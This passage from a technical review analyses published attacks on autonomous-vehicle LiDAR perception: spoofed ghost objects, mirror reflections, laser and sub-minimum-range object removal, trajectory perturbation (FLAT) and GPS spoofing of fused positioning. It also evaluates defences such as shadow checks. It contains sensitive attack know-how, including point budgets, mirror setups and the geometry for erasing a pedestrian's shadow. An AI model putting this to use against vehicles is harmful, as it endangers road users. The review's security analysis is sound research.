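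In an empty KITTI scene, 4 m² of road at that distance returned 288 points on average, so 19 m² should return about 1,350. Each false point replaces at most one true point, so an attacker with 200 false points would leave at least 1,150 true points in place. A real car would have left almost none in that area, so the fake car fails the test.

Real shadows are not perfectly empty, because tall objects behind them and errors in the box leave stray points, mostly near the edges. The software therefore considers only points within 20 cm of the ground and gives each one the weight

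0.5^(*a*/α) × 0.5^(*b*/α)

where *a* runs from 0 at the near end of the shadow to 1 at the far end, *b* runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α sets how fast the weight falls. The average weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the anomaly score, and a score above 0.2 counts as suspicious. With α = 1, evenly spread points would score 0.36. The road points behind the ghost car would score somewhat higher because they are denser near the sensor.

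The researchers tested this on 600 simulated ghosts between 5 and 8 m away, split equally among cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and report 94% accuracy. The test also flagged 6.9% of real objects as ghosts, which is far too many if the car ignores every flagged object. A second step, which looks for clusters of points in the shadow, can correct some of these errors. Most of the ghosts the test missed were in places where the LiDAR already received few reflections from the ground, and an attacker could choose such a place deliberately.

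Distance also helps the attacker. Between 15 and 20 m, 4 m² of road returns about 196 points, roughly the number a laser can replace. The researchers therefore claim protection only against ghost vehicles within 10 m, which are the most likely to cause sudden braking.

### Turning the shadow test against real objects

An attacker could exploit a defence that rejects objects by putting false points into a real pedestrian's shadow, so that the software dismisses the pedestrian as a ghost. *Shadow-Catcher* tests this attack. Because the score is an average, a single point in the most heavily weighted place is enough to make a real shadow suspicious.

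The second step is then the only protection. It measures the number of clusters in the shadow and the average number of points per cluster, and a classifier uses both to decide whether the shadow looks like a ghost's or like a real one with a few added points. The two are usually easy to distinguish, since 86.2% of real shadows contained no clusters, compared with 4.4% of ghost shadows. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the classifier's exact decision boundary and can place every point where it is needed. Starting from a shadow without clusters, this attacker needed at least 200 points.

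This leaves no safety margin, because Sun and colleagues' laser had already added 200 points. The remaining 13.8% of real shadows already contain clusters, and some of them probably require fewer added points. However, the assumed attacker is much more precise than any laser in these studies. A denser LiDAR would help the defender, as long as the number of false points did not grow with it.

### Ghosts made with mirrors

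A mirror can create false points without a laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors both to add ghosts and to remove a real object. A beam that hits the mirror bounces to some other surface and returns the same way. The sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line and reports the distance

*r* = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the surface

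If the mirror is 5 m from the LiDAR and a wall is 3 m from the mirror, the LiDAR reports part of the wall's mirror image, 8 m away and behind the mirror. Unlike laser spoofing, this doesn't require the attacker to get the timing right or aim at a moving sensor. The image of a fixed wall in a fixed mirror also stays in the same place as the car approaches. Tu and colleagues had doubted that lasers could achieve such consistency.

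Yahia and colleagues put mirror tiles at the edge of a junction and drove past at 8 km/h in a car with a 128-beam LiDAR. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with CenterPoint as its detector. False points appeared in all trials and became denser as the mirror area grew from 0.18 to 0.6 m². With the smallest area, Autoware reported an unknown object. It reported a car with 65% confidence when there were four tiles and 74% when there were six. In further runs with six tiles, the car drove itself and stopped for the false detection.

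Unlike the two laser studies, this one provides evidence from a moving vehicle. The tests took place at one site, in dry weather, at walking pace or slightly faster. The researchers report that the vehicle stopped in "every successful attack", so it is unclear how many attempts failed. The attacker also has less choice than with a laser, because the ghost can only be a reflection of something nearby.

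Defences based on occlusion may have more trouble with mirrors. A laser replaces individual points and leaves the beams between them untouched, whereas a mirror diverts every beam that hits it. Nothing behind the mirror returns a point along those beams, so CARLO would classify a ghost that fits within the mirror's outline as solid, and the ghost would have roughly the shadow of a real object. But a car's bounding box is much larger than 0.6 m², and beams that pass beside the mirror would still cross the box. It is not known which effect matters more, because the only defence Yahia and colleagues tried in practice was a thermal camera, which showed no heat from the ghost itself.

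In an object-removal test, a 60 by 40 cm mirror stood in front of a traffic cone 4 m from the car. An opaque board would also hide the cone, but the LiDAR would then detect the board. An upright mirror reflects downward beams onto the road in front of it, and the sensor places those points behind the mirror at road level. Autoware therefore marked the space occupied by the cone and mirror as free to drive through. The cone's points disappeared at all four mirror angles, in two runs of about 100 sweeps each.

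The car stood still during these removal trials, unlike in the ghost vehicle trials, so they don't show whether the removal attack works on a moving car. A mirror that hides a cone from one position may reveal it from another, and a small cone is much easier to hide than a car. The mirror stood out in the thermal image as a cool rectangle against the warm road, but thermal imaging would be less useful for spotting it when the two are at similar temperatures.

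## Removing a real object by displacing its laser returns

An attacker at the roadside can use a laser to remove an object's points from the LiDAR data without touching the object or the car. By contrast, the mirror that hid a traffic cone in Yahia and colleagues' test had to stand right in front of the cone. Hau and colleagues proposed the laser method in 2021 and called it an object removal attack. The equipment is the same as for a ghost vehicle, but the false points are useful mainly because they replace true ones.

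### One beam, two echoes

Suppose a laser beam hits a pedestrian 12 m away, and the echo reaches the sensor 80 nanoseconds after the pulse left. An attacker sends a stronger flash that arrives 20 nanoseconds after the echo. If the sensor keeps only the strongest return in each direction, it discards the true echo and reports a point at 15 m on the same beam. The pedestrian's bounding box is less than a metre deep, so the point is well outside it.

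The shift multiplies all three of the point's coordinates by 15/12, or 1.25. If the sensor is 2 m above the road and the beam hit the pedestrian 1 m below the sensor's height, the false point is 1.25 m below the sensor's height, or 0.75 m above the road. The detector now receives one fewer point on the pedestrian and a stray point behind them.

The same shift may not be enough for a car. The bounding box of a 3.9 m long car with its rear at 12 m extends to 15.9 m, so a point moved to 15 m is still inside. Hau and colleagues want the points to leave the box, but their published algorithm adds a random distance without checking where each point ends up. Some displaced points may have stayed inside the cars' boxes, which would make the attack look weaker on cars than it could be.

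The attack also depends on which returns the sensor is set to report. A LiDAR that reports the last return would report the false one even if it were weaker, because it arrives later. A LiDAR that reports two returns per direction could keep the true point as well as the false one, so none of the pedestrian's points might be lost.

### Choosing the points at random

ORA-Random, the attack that Hau and colleagues tested, considers only the points on the target that fall within a 10-degree window starting at the left edge of the target's box, because Sun and colleagues' laser could not cover more. It randomly selects some of these points, up to a budget of between 10 and 200, and moves each one farther away along its beam by a random distance.

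The window limits the attack at close range. The back of a car fits inside it at 12 m but not at 6 m, where the attack cannot displace the points on the right-hand side however large the budget is.

The attacker needs no access to the detector or its outputs, but does need the positions of the target's box and the points inside it, as the victim's sensor records them. Hau and colleagues suggest that an attacker near the road could detect the objects independently and convert their coordinates to the car's point of view. This is harder when the car is moving, because its beams strike new spots in every sweep. The random selection helps because the attack does not depend on any particular point.

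### Results on KITTI

Hau and colleagues applied the attack to KITTI's validation scenes and ran the detectors PointRCNN and Point-GNN on the altered scenes. Point-GNN links neighbouring points into a graph and passes information along the links. The table gives average precision in per cent at KITTI's moderate difficulty, with a required IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

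| Points displaced | PointRCNN, cars | PointRCNN, pedestrians | PointRCNN, cyclists | Point-GNN, cars | Point-GNN, pedestrians | Point-GNN, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.61 | 54.88 | 56.33 | 88.82 | 70.34 | 64.44 |
| 10 | 65.09 | 42.96 | 39.04 | 78.33 | 70.25 | 64.17 |
| 20 | 59.57 | 40.38 | 31.67 | 71.38 | 64.01 | 52.78 |
| 40 | 54.36 | 35.84 | 24.36 | 62.50 | 55.57 | 36.70 |
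| 60 | 48.01 | 31.97 | 19.14 | 53.71 | 48.10 | 26.98 |
| 100 | 40.97 | 28.46 | 15.75 | 43.89 | 39.24 | 16.06 |
| 200 | 31.05 | 19.02 | 9.43 | 28.01 | 26.64 | 3.66 |

The first few displaced points do disproportionate damage to PointRCNN. Displacing ten points lowers its AP on cars by 13.5 percentage points, and displacing another 190 lowers it by a further 34. Displacing ten points on a pedestrian or cyclist hardly affects Point-GNN. Hau and colleagues do not explain this difference, and it cannot come from the number of points per object, because both detectors received the same scenes.

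Average precision also falls when a detector reports false boxes, for instance around the displaced points, so these figures are not the share of objects hidden. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, is a more direct measure. With up to 200 displaced points, both detectors found fewer than a quarter of the pedestrians and cyclists.

Objects close to the car were much harder to hide. Hau and colleagues write that the attack "does not drastically damage the recall" for them, although it had some effect even within 11 m. This is probably because near objects return more points. An attacker who can displace 200 points can move only a tenth of the roughly 2,000 that a car returns at 5 to 8 m, but nearly all of the roughly 200 that it returns at 20 m. A pedestrian has a little over a third of the area of a car's rear, so it should return only 200 points at about 12 or 13 m. This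 rough estimate fits the finding that the attack is highly effective on smaller objects beyond 11 m.

The same pattern appears across KITTI's difficulty levels. "Easy" objects are large in the camera image and barely obscured, so most are close. Displacing 60 points lowered Point-GNN's AP by 9.6 percentage points on easy cars, from 89.9 to 80.3, but by 35.1 on moderate ones.

Hau and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, by editing recorded point clouds, and left physical tests to future work. The simulation applied physical limits, but these again came from a 16-beam sensor, while the scenes came from a 64-beam one. It also assumed that every false return is stronger than the echo it replaces. That assumption is least safe for near objects, which reflect more light back to the sensor and are the most dangerous to hide. Hau and colleagues also seem to have given every object of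 the attacked class its own budget, but one laser with a 10-degree window could not attack every car that way in a street full of parked cars.

### Points too close to keep

False points can also go in front of the target. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) placed them very close to the sensor, where software deletes them, and called this a physical removal attack.

The attack works in two steps. A strong false return first replaces the true one, as in Hau and colleagues' attack. The false point is closer than a minimum distance, usually less than a metre, so the LiDAR system discards it as unreliable or as a reflection from the car's own roof, and neither point is left. The sensor's firmware, its driver and the driving software can each apply such a filter, and the false point only has to be closer than the largest of their thresholds. Setting the software thresholds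 to zero doesn't prevent the attack, because the firmware of the Velodyne VLP-16 has its own threshold, which car makers usually cannot change.

The attacker only needs to cover the directions in which the target lies, without knowing where the target's points are or controlling any distance precisely. The attack also worked on the VLP-16 when the sensor was set to record two returns. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the strength of their false light, which left no other echo for the sensor to record.

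In an indoor bench test with the laser 2.5 m from the sensor, they could reliably remove every point in a region 45 degrees wide. On the VLP-16 that is 3,600 points, compared with the 200 that Hau and colleagues had assumed. At a distance *d*, a region with the angle Δθ has the width

2 *d* sin(Δθ / 2)

so 45 degrees covers 3.1 m at a distance of 4 m. Outdoors, the number of removed points fell as the laser moved back to 10 m, and it was lower by day than by night, possibly because sunlight contains the same infrared wavelength.

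In the clearest outdoor demonstration, the sensor was on top of a parked vehicle and the attack laser was at the roadside, 8 m away. A pedestrian crossed in front of the sensor at a distance of 4 m. For about 17 seconds, while the pedestrian was inside the attacked region, all the points on the pedestrian disappeared, along with the cluster that Autoware had formed from them.

To attack a moving vehicle, Cao and colleagues added a camera to track the sensor and steer the laser. A car drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead. The attack removed all the cone's points in 83.6% of cases and at least 90% of them in 92.7%, the figure in the abstract. With a small robot moving at 0.1 m/s towards a pedestrian, the rates were 85.4% and 95.9%. Points remained mostly because the laser was aimed imprecisely.

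The car's success rates are consistent with 46 and 51 frames out of 55, which would be only a few seconds of recording. The removal of points still has the highest grade of evidence, a demonstration with a moving vehicle. But the car was moving at walking pace, and success was counted when points disappeared, whether or not a detector missed the cone.

### How much has to disappear

Cao and colleagues measured the effect on detectors in simulation. They took 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, between 6 and 28 m away, and deleted the objects' points within a window that they widened one degree at a time. They chose objects that Apollo detected with high confidence, to make the test harder for the attacker.

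Complete removal took 8 degrees for the pedestrians and 24 for the vehicles, but the detectors failed at smaller angles. PointPillars' average confidence dropped below its detection threshold at 2 degrees for pedestrians and 6 for vehicles. For Apollo, this took 3 and 15 degrees. The Apollo figures probably overstate the danger, because Cao and colleagues counted Apollo's confidence as zero when it merged the leftover points with a nearby obstacle or split them into several obstacles, and a car might well brake in either case.

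Adding camera images did not prevent the attack in these tests. Three systems that combine cameras with LiDAR received unaltered images, but removing the LiDAR points cut vehicle detection from 72% to 6% for Frustum-ConvNet, from 82% to 8% for AVOD, and from 44% to zero for Autoware's combined detector. Autoware's detector confirms an obstacle only if the boxes from the two sensors overlap by at least half, so it rejects any camera detection that has no matching LiDAR detection. It missed more than half of the vehicles even without an attack.

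CARLO, which Sun and colleagues designed as a defence against ghost vehicles, made the attack slightly easier. The window at which PointPillars missed vehicles completely averaged 8.8 degrees without CARLO and 8.0 degrees with it. For pedestrians, the angle fell from 3.3 to 2.7 degrees. CARLO rejected boxes that PointPillars still produced, because a real object that has lost most of its points looks like a ghost made of a few false ones.

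### Sending the points far away

*PLA-LiDAR* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a laser system that can inject up to 4,200 false points, with better control over their arrangement. It describes two hiding attacks, one "naive" and one based on optimisation, and reports tests on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. According to *Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2024), such attacks remove an object by moving its points either very far away or closer than the LiDAR's minimum distance. The first method resembles Hau and colleagues' original idea but uses about 20 times as many points, enough to cover a whole car at close range.

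An optimised attack can also hide an object without displacing its points. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* describes adding false points above an object, only in directions where the sensor has a beam. This is closer to Tu and colleagues' rooftop object, except that it uses laser light instead of a couch.

Suzuki and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues reached about 15 m in physical tests, compared with 10 m for Cao and colleagues. Their target vehicle moved at 5 km/h, but the laser travelled alongside it at the same speed and a person aimed it by hand. Suzuki and colleagues later attacked a car approaching a roadside laser at 35 km/h, which is a harder aiming problem because the car moves relative to the laser.

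*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports hiding a target with electromagnetic interference instead of light. The interference disturbs the sensor's electronics, so it does not have to be aimed precisely. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR, treats point removal and the injection of false objects as the two main attack modes.

### Finding a hidden object by its shadow

An object that a detector misses may still block the laser and leave a LiDAR shadow. Hau and Demetriou use this shadow to find the object. *Shadow-Catcher* can't find missed objects because it needs a detected box to start from.

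The software examines an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car. It divides a thin layer at road level into 30 cm cubes, marks the cubes that contain no points, and groups neighbouring empty cubes into shadows. It then traces a narrow pyramid from each empty cube back to the sensor and collects the points inside the pyramid. If some of those points belong to no detected object, the software groups them and reports an obstacle there.

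In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched 98.4% of labelled objects (10,259 of 10,426) to a shadow. Most of the missed objects were near the edge of the area, where an object's shadow can fall outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9%, but many of the false positives were road dividers and traffic lights, which KITTI does not label but a car should still avoid.

The method is worse at measuring objects than at finding them. Its boxes overlapped the labelled ones with an average IoU of only 33.2%, because they enclose just the points in the traced pyramids. The near edge of the box was off by 1.8 m on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 m. Processing took 36.5 seconds per scene, while a sensor turning ten times a second completes a sweep every 0.1 seconds. Hau and Demetriou accept that this is too slow for driving and suggest using the method to analyse recordings.

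The 98.4% also comes from emulated rather than actual attacks. Hau and Demetriou deleted the object's label and left its points untouched. That is reasonable for Tu and colleagues' rooftop object, which fools the detector without removing the car's returns, but less so for an object removal attack. Hau and Demetriou argue that such an attack moves points only a short distance and does not affect the shadow, but the geometry suggests otherwise for some points. With the sensor 2 m above the road, a beam that hits a pedestrian 40 cm above the road at 12 m would reach road level at 15 m, so the displaced point lands in the layer that the software expects to be empty.

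A few such points probably wouldn't defeat the method. The other displaced points stay on the same beams and lie above the road, so the software could still group them and report an obstacle a few metres too far away.

### When the shadow no longer helps

Cao and colleagues reimplemented the shadow method and tested it on 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles from which their attack had removed every point. It detected none of them. The empty region remained, but no points lay between it and the sensor for the software to report as an obstacle.

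They therefore changed the test to look for shadows, or empty regions, that don't match any detected object. If these shadows total more than about 15 cubic metres, the software reports an attack. The test caught 91.2% of 80 attacks but also raised an alarm in 17.5% of 80 normal scenes. At ten sweeps a second, that would average nearly two false alarms a second.

Their second defence is simpler and much more accurate. It sorts all the points by horizontal direction and looks for a gap of more than one degree. Such gaps are normally rare because at least the lowest beams hit the road. The check detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded with the VLP-16. It raised false alarms in 0.02% of KITTI scenes and took 7.9 milliseconds per scene. It shows where the car's view is blocked, but not what is there.

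The alarm detects only attacks that leave a gap in the returns. Cao and colleagues state that it does not extend to Hau and colleagues' attack, which returns a point in every direction. Moving an object's points very far away would probably also avoid the alarm, because it leaves no gap, but it would still leave an unexplained shadow on the road.

To make the shadow disappear as well, an attacker would have to put the false points where the beams would have hit the road if the object had not been there. For a sensor at height *H* and a beam that strikes the object at height *h* and distance *d*, that distance is

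*d H* / (*H* − *h*)

If the sensor is 2 m above the ground and the pedestrian is 12 m away, a point 50 cm up the pedestrian has to move to 16 m, a point 1 m up to 24 m, and a point 1.5 m up to 48 m. Random distances would not produce this pattern. The attacker would also have to replace nearly all of the pedestrian's returns, roughly 200 by the earlier estimate. That is at the limit of Sun and colleagues' laser but a small part of the 4,200 points Jin and colleagues report. Hau and Demetriou acknowledge that an attacker could fill the shadow with false points, but leave testing this to future work.

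## Perturbing the vehicle's estimate of its own trajectory

In *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, Li and colleagues present FLAT, an attack that alters a car's estimate of its own movement during a LiDAR sweep. The car's software then puts the points in the wrong places, even though every measured distance is correct. Mirrors, lasers and roof cargo instead change the distances themselves. Attacks on trajectory prediction are a separate family. They mislead a car about where another vehicle will go, as *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* explains.

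### Correcting a sweep for the car's movement

Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s towards a wall 20 m away, and its LiDAR takes 0.05 seconds to complete a sweep that starts and ends facing forwards. The car moves 1.5 m during the sweep, so the first beams measure 20 m and the last ones 18.5 m, and the raw points show two walls 1.5 m apart. Motion compensation corrects this by adding 1.5 m to the last measurements. If the software overestimates the car's speed by 2 m/s, it adds 1.6 m instead, and the two sets of points end up 0.1 m apart.

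Li and colleagues cite a vehicle whose VLP-16 delivers each sweep in 76 packets of points, each about 4.74 degrees wide. The software moves a point *p* in packet *n* to

*q* = *Rₙ p* + *tₙ*

The three numbers in *tₙ* correct for the distance the car has covered between that packet and a reference time, and the 3 by 3 matrix *Rₙ* corrects for any turning.

### How gradients reach the trajectory

A small change in *Rₙ* or *tₙ* causes a small change in *q*, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to the poses. Let *g* be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to one corrected point. Then

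gradient for *tₙ* = Σ *g*

gradient for the entry of *Rₙ* in row *i* and column *j* = Σ *gᵢ pⱼ*

where both sums run over the points in the packet. Take two points straight ahead, 10 m and 40 m away, and let the sideways component of *g* be 1 for both. The gradient for a sideways shift is 2. For the matrix entry that turns forward distance into sideways movement, it is 10 + 40 = 50. An error in orientation has more effect on distant points, while an error in position moves all points equally.

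The attacker controls far fewer variables than someone who edits points. With 100 packets, the attacker chooses 300 position errors, rather than three coordinates for every point in the sweep. Each error moves all the points in its sector together. The number of packets also stays the same from sweep to sweep, so the attacker can reuse the same errors on another sweep, which is not possible with changes to individual points.

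### The FLAT attack

Li and colleagues attacked PointRCNN because gradients pass from its output back to the point coordinates. To restore the distortion that nuScenes had already removed, they interpolated 100 poses between two labelled samples. Positions follow a straight line:

*t*(*n*) = *t*(*A*) + (*n* / 100) × (*t*(*B*) − *t*(*A*))

where *A* and *B* are the two samples. If the car moved 5 m between them, packet 40 gets a position 2 m along the way. Orientations turn at a constant rate from the first sample to the second.

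The attack then adds an error δ to each pose and improves it by projected gradient descent:

δ ← clip(δ − α × sign of the gradient)

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number changes by the same amount, α. Clipping keeps the position error within 10 cm along each axis and the error in each matrix entry within 0.01. The search takes 20 steps.

In the main experiments, the step size α equals the 10 cm limit. If the search starts from zero, the first step moves every number with a nonzero gradient to plus or minus 10 cm, and later steps can only move it to zero or to either limit. Smaller steps gave similar results. The search therefore mostly determines the direction of each change, and neighbouring packets can change in opposite directions.

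The smoother version models the position error as a cubic curve, so the attacker chooses only 12 numbers, four coefficients for each axis. As printed, the formula clips the coefficients instead of the resulting displacement. If time runs from 0 to 1 and each coefficient can reach 10 cm, the error could reach 40 cm at the end of the sweep, so the cubic attack may have had a looser limit than the others.

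### Noise does most of the damage

Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) measured average precision on nuScenes cars at an IoU of 0.7, using 1,000 validation samples. Their released code, *FLAT*, takes the first 1,000 of 6,019 samples by default. Those would come from only about 25 of the 150 validation drives, so many would show nearly the same scene.

PointRCNN's AP on easy cars was 47.44 before the attacks. The table shows its AP after random errors and after the strongest optimised errors, which targeted the classification part of PointRCNN's second stage.

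| Poses altered in | AP with random errors | AP with FLAT | Share of FLAT's effect that random errors reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 17.00 | 11.72 | 85% |
| Orientation | 12.30 | 2.35 | 78% |
| Both | 5.66 | 0.19 | 88% |

The cubic version lowered AP to 12.51, almost as far as independent position errors did. FLAT also lowered the accuracy of a second detector that Li and colleagues had not used to compute the errors.

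Random errors alone cause most of the fall, so it requires neither optimisation nor an attacker. The comparison slightly favours the random errors, because 10 cm and 0.01 were their standard deviations but FLAT's limits, and about a third of the random errors exceeded those limits. But FLAT's errors were mostly at the limits, so the typical size was similar. Li and colleagues call the effect of random noise a warning for the field.

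Random errors of the same size did much less harm when each point received its own error, leaving an AP of 30.09. This is probably because errors in single points average out over a car, while an error in a packet moves a large part of the car together. With 100 packets, each covers 3.6 degrees, or about 1.3 m at 20 m, so a car 1.8 m wide at that distance falls into two or three packets.

Badly compensated sweeps can occur without an attack, and benchmarks have begun to include them. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, two degraded datasets whose 27 types of corruption include faulty motion compensation.

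### A doubtful starting figure

Li and colleagues also attacked the part of PointRCNN that adjusts the final box. In all 18 settings in their supplement, AP on easy cars ended between 25.99 and 26.30, whether they altered position, orientation or both. These results are hard to reconcile with a starting AP of 47.44. Li and colleagues conclude that attacking this part has no significant effect, but do not explain why AP still fell by about 21 points.

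If those attacks had moved the poses close to the limits, they should have done about as much damage as random errors, which left an AP of 17.00 or less. More likely, this part of the network returned no usable gradient, so the poses hardly moved. That would explain why AP at 30 to 50 m was 2.16 before the attack and 2.16 or 2.17 after it, but not why AP on easy cars changed from 47.44.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues added a penalty for moving the points. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced one measure of the change in the point cloud by 97%, but AP on easy cars rose only to 23.65. Either PointRCNN is extremely sensitive to tiny changes, or its AP without perturbation was closer to 26 than to 47 under the conditions of the attack.

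If the starting AP were 26, FLAT's position errors would cut AP by 55% instead of 75%, and random errors would reproduce 63% of that effect instead of 85%. The combined attack would still reduce AP to almost zero, so the main finding would still hold.

### Missed cars and misplaced cars

The true boxes stay where they are while the attack moves the points, so a detector that fits its boxes perfectly to the moved points still loses AP. If a box of width *w* is off by *s* to the side and otherwise correct, then

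IoU = (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*)

An orientation error of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, shifts a point at a distance of 50 m by 50 cm. For a car 1.8 m wide, the IoU is then 1.3 / 2.3, or 0.57. The IoU falls below 0.7 once the box is 32 cm off, which happens at a distance of 32 m.

That distance matters little for the headline figures, because PointRCNN detected almost nothing beyond 30 m to begin with. Closer cars can fail the test when the error has two components. An error of 0.01 in both heading and pitch moves a car 20 m away by 20 cm to the side and 20 cm up or down. If the car is 1.5 m high, the IoU is

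(1.6 × 1.3) / (2 × 1.8 × 1.5 − 1.6 × 1.3) = 0.63

With such an error, displacement alone turns every car beyond about 15 m into a miss.

The margin for position errors is smaller. Shifting a 4.4 m long box by 10 cm along each of the three axes lowers its IoU to 0.76, so a box that was perfect before the attack would still count as a correct detection at the 0.7 threshold. Real boxes are rarely perfect, and one with an IoU of 0.75 before the attack could easily drop below 0.7.

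This geometry can explain much of the lost AP even if the detector still outputs a box for every car. Li and colleagues' examples are mixed. In one, position errors shifted the predicted boxes only slightly, orientation errors hid two cars, and both together added four false detections. In another, the combined attack hid eight of eleven vehicles. A detector with an AP near zero may therefore still be detecting some cars, although Li and colleagues describe it as blind. They did not report how many cars had no box nearby, which would have distinguished missed cars from misplaced boxes.

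### Matrices that are not rotations

FLAT changes the nine entries of *Rₙ* independently. A matrix describes a rotation only if its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and random changes to the entries break both conditions. If the car has not turned, *Rₙ* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.01 to each of the ones stretches the packet by 1%, which no error in orientation can do, and moves a car from 50 m away to 50.5 m.

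A small genuine rotation has three free numbers: heading, pitch and roll. The other six in FLAT's matrix stretch and shear the points. The paper describes clipping the entries but no step that turns the result back into a rotation. (It also gives the error matrix a 1 in its bottom-right corner, where a perturbation added to a pose should have a 0. This is probably a misprint.)

The flaw probably inflates the results only moderately. All the points in a packet lie in nearly the same horizontal direction, so the matrix can in effect move them sideways, vertically, or nearer and farther. A genuine rotation can also move them sideways and vertically, but it can't change their distance. For the car 20 m away, adding a 20 cm error in distance lowers the IoU from 0.63 to 0.58, which doesn't change whether the car counts as missed. The 11.72 for position errors does not depend on the matrix and is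 the most reliable of the three figures.

### What a false position would have to do

Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker could produce the pose errors by spoofing GPS, transmitting false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. They did not spoof a receiver, and no later published test of FLAT seems to have done so.

Motion compensation depends on how the pose changes during a sweep. A constant 3 m error in the car's satellite-based position estimate shifts every pose equally, so the corrected points stay in the right places relative to the car. Li and colleagues mention disturbances in the upper atmosphere that shift these estimates by 2 to 10 m, but such errors would not affect the point cloud unless they changed considerably within a twentieth of a second.

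The experiment by Li and colleagues makes the required change look slower than it is. They treated each sweep as lasting 0.5 seconds, the interval between labelled nuScenes samples, although a footnote gives the real duration as 0.05 seconds. This affects how much false motion the car's other sensors would have to fail to reveal, but not where the position errors put the points, because the distortion the researchers add and then remove cancels out.

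| Error | False motion over 0.5 s | False motion over 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|
| Position drifts by 10 cm | 0.2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Position drifts by 10 cm and returns | 3.2 m/s² | 320 m/s² |
| Heading drifts by 0.01 radians | 1.1 degrees per second | 11.5 degrees per second |
| Neighbouring packets differ by 20 cm | 40 m/s | 400 m/s |

The error in the first row is conceivable, since 2 m/s is 7% of the speed of a car travelling at 30 m/s. The error in the last row, which FLAT's independent errors permit, is faster than sound. Even the smooth cubic version can bend out and back within a sweep, which requires a false acceleration of more than 30 times gravity at the sweep's real duration. Li and colleagues added a penalty to make the errors smoother, but it only lowered their measure of variation from 0.18 to 0.17.

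A car normally carries an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and turning directly. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives the update rates in Baidu Apollo's positioning software as once a second for satellite positions, five times a second for positions from matching LiDAR scans to a map, and 200 times a second for the IMU. A sweep of 0.05 seconds therefore contains ten IMU readings, and only one sweep in 20 contains a new satellite position. Someone who controls the satellite signal could cause at most one jump in a sweep, not 100 separately chosen errors.

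### Where driving software gets its motion

A car's exposure depends on what its compensation software takes as input. Apollo appears the more exposed of the two open-source platforms. According to *Velodyne*, a page of Apollo's driver documentation, compensation looks up the vehicle's pose and cannot run without the satellite-navigation driver. But Apollo's code looks up only two poses, for the earliest and latest points in the sweep, and interpolates between them. An attacker can therefore only make the position error grow steadily over the sweep, by about 1 mm per packet if it reaches 10 cm, so cars in the point cloud shift slightly but keep their shape.

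Autoware corrects each point for the car's motion during a scan without needing a satellite position. According to the documentation page *distortion_corrector*, the software works out when the sensor recorded each point, computes how far the car had travelled since the start of the scan, and moves the point accordingly. The inputs are the vehicle's speed and turn rate and data from the IMU, according to the *point cloud* documentation. In the default settings listed in *cuda pointcloud preprocessor*, the turn rate comes from the IMU.

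LiDAR makers also recommend inertial data. Ouster's *Motion Compensation* describes adding up IMU readings, taken 100 to 1,000 times a second, to get a pose for every moment of the sweep. Livox notes that this method needs a starting speed from another source. If the software took that speed from a position estimate that includes GPS, a spoofed satellite signal could affect it. A worked example from MathWorks fuses GPS and IMU data before correcting the points, so satellite data does sometimes reach this step.

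The easiest defence is to compensate for motion without satellite positioning. A car needs satellites or a map to locate itself in the world, but motion compensation only requires its movement over a twentieth of a second. An IMU and wheel-speed measurements should give that movement with much smaller errors than those FLAT relies on.

### Spoofing a fused position

*Drift with Devil* tests whether combining several position sources really filters out large spoofing errors. Shen and colleagues attacked Apollo's positioning software, which combines satellite, LiDAR and inertial data with a Kalman filter. The filter keeps an estimate of the car's position and a measure of how uncertain it is. Each new measurement pulls the estimate towards itself by a fraction

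*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance of the estimate and *R* that of the measurement. (The real filter does this for position, velocity and orientation together.) A statistical test flags any measurement whose squared distance from the estimate is more than 3.841 × (*P* + *R*), and the filter discards it or reduces its influence. In the simple case where the filter discards flagged measurements, the most that one false position can shift the estimate is

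1.96 × *P* / √(*P* + *R*)

This comes to about 7 cm if the estimate and the satellite position each have a standard deviation of 5 cm, and about 18 cm if the estimate's standard deviation doubles to 10 cm. The filter is easier to mislead when its estimate is uncertain, and that uncertainty also makes the attack hard to stop once it has begun.

Shen and colleagues searched for the most harmful series of ten false positions, one per second. With noise-free simulated data, none moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm, because the first false position could shift it by only 6 cm and the LiDAR positions soon pulled it back. On a recorded drive, false positions could move the estimate by more than 2 m in 14% of the ten-second windows. In those windows the filter was already uncertain, and the false positions pulled the estimate so far that the correct LiDAR positions began to fail the outlier test.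 The error then grew exponentially because nothing was left to correct it.

In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits for such a period while following the car and applying a small constant offset, then increases the offset once the car starts to drift within its lane. On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes available, at least 97% of attempts moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% moved it far enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Those rates are for the best settings for each drive. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings using other drives, the rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%.

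This evidence also comes from simulation, as Shen and colleagues cited cost and legal restrictions for not attacking a real vehicle. For five of the six drives, they had no map for the LiDAR positioning and assumed that the positioning was always right, which should have made the attack harder. They ran the positioning software that Apollo uses, whereas Li and colleagues perturbed the poses directly without running any.

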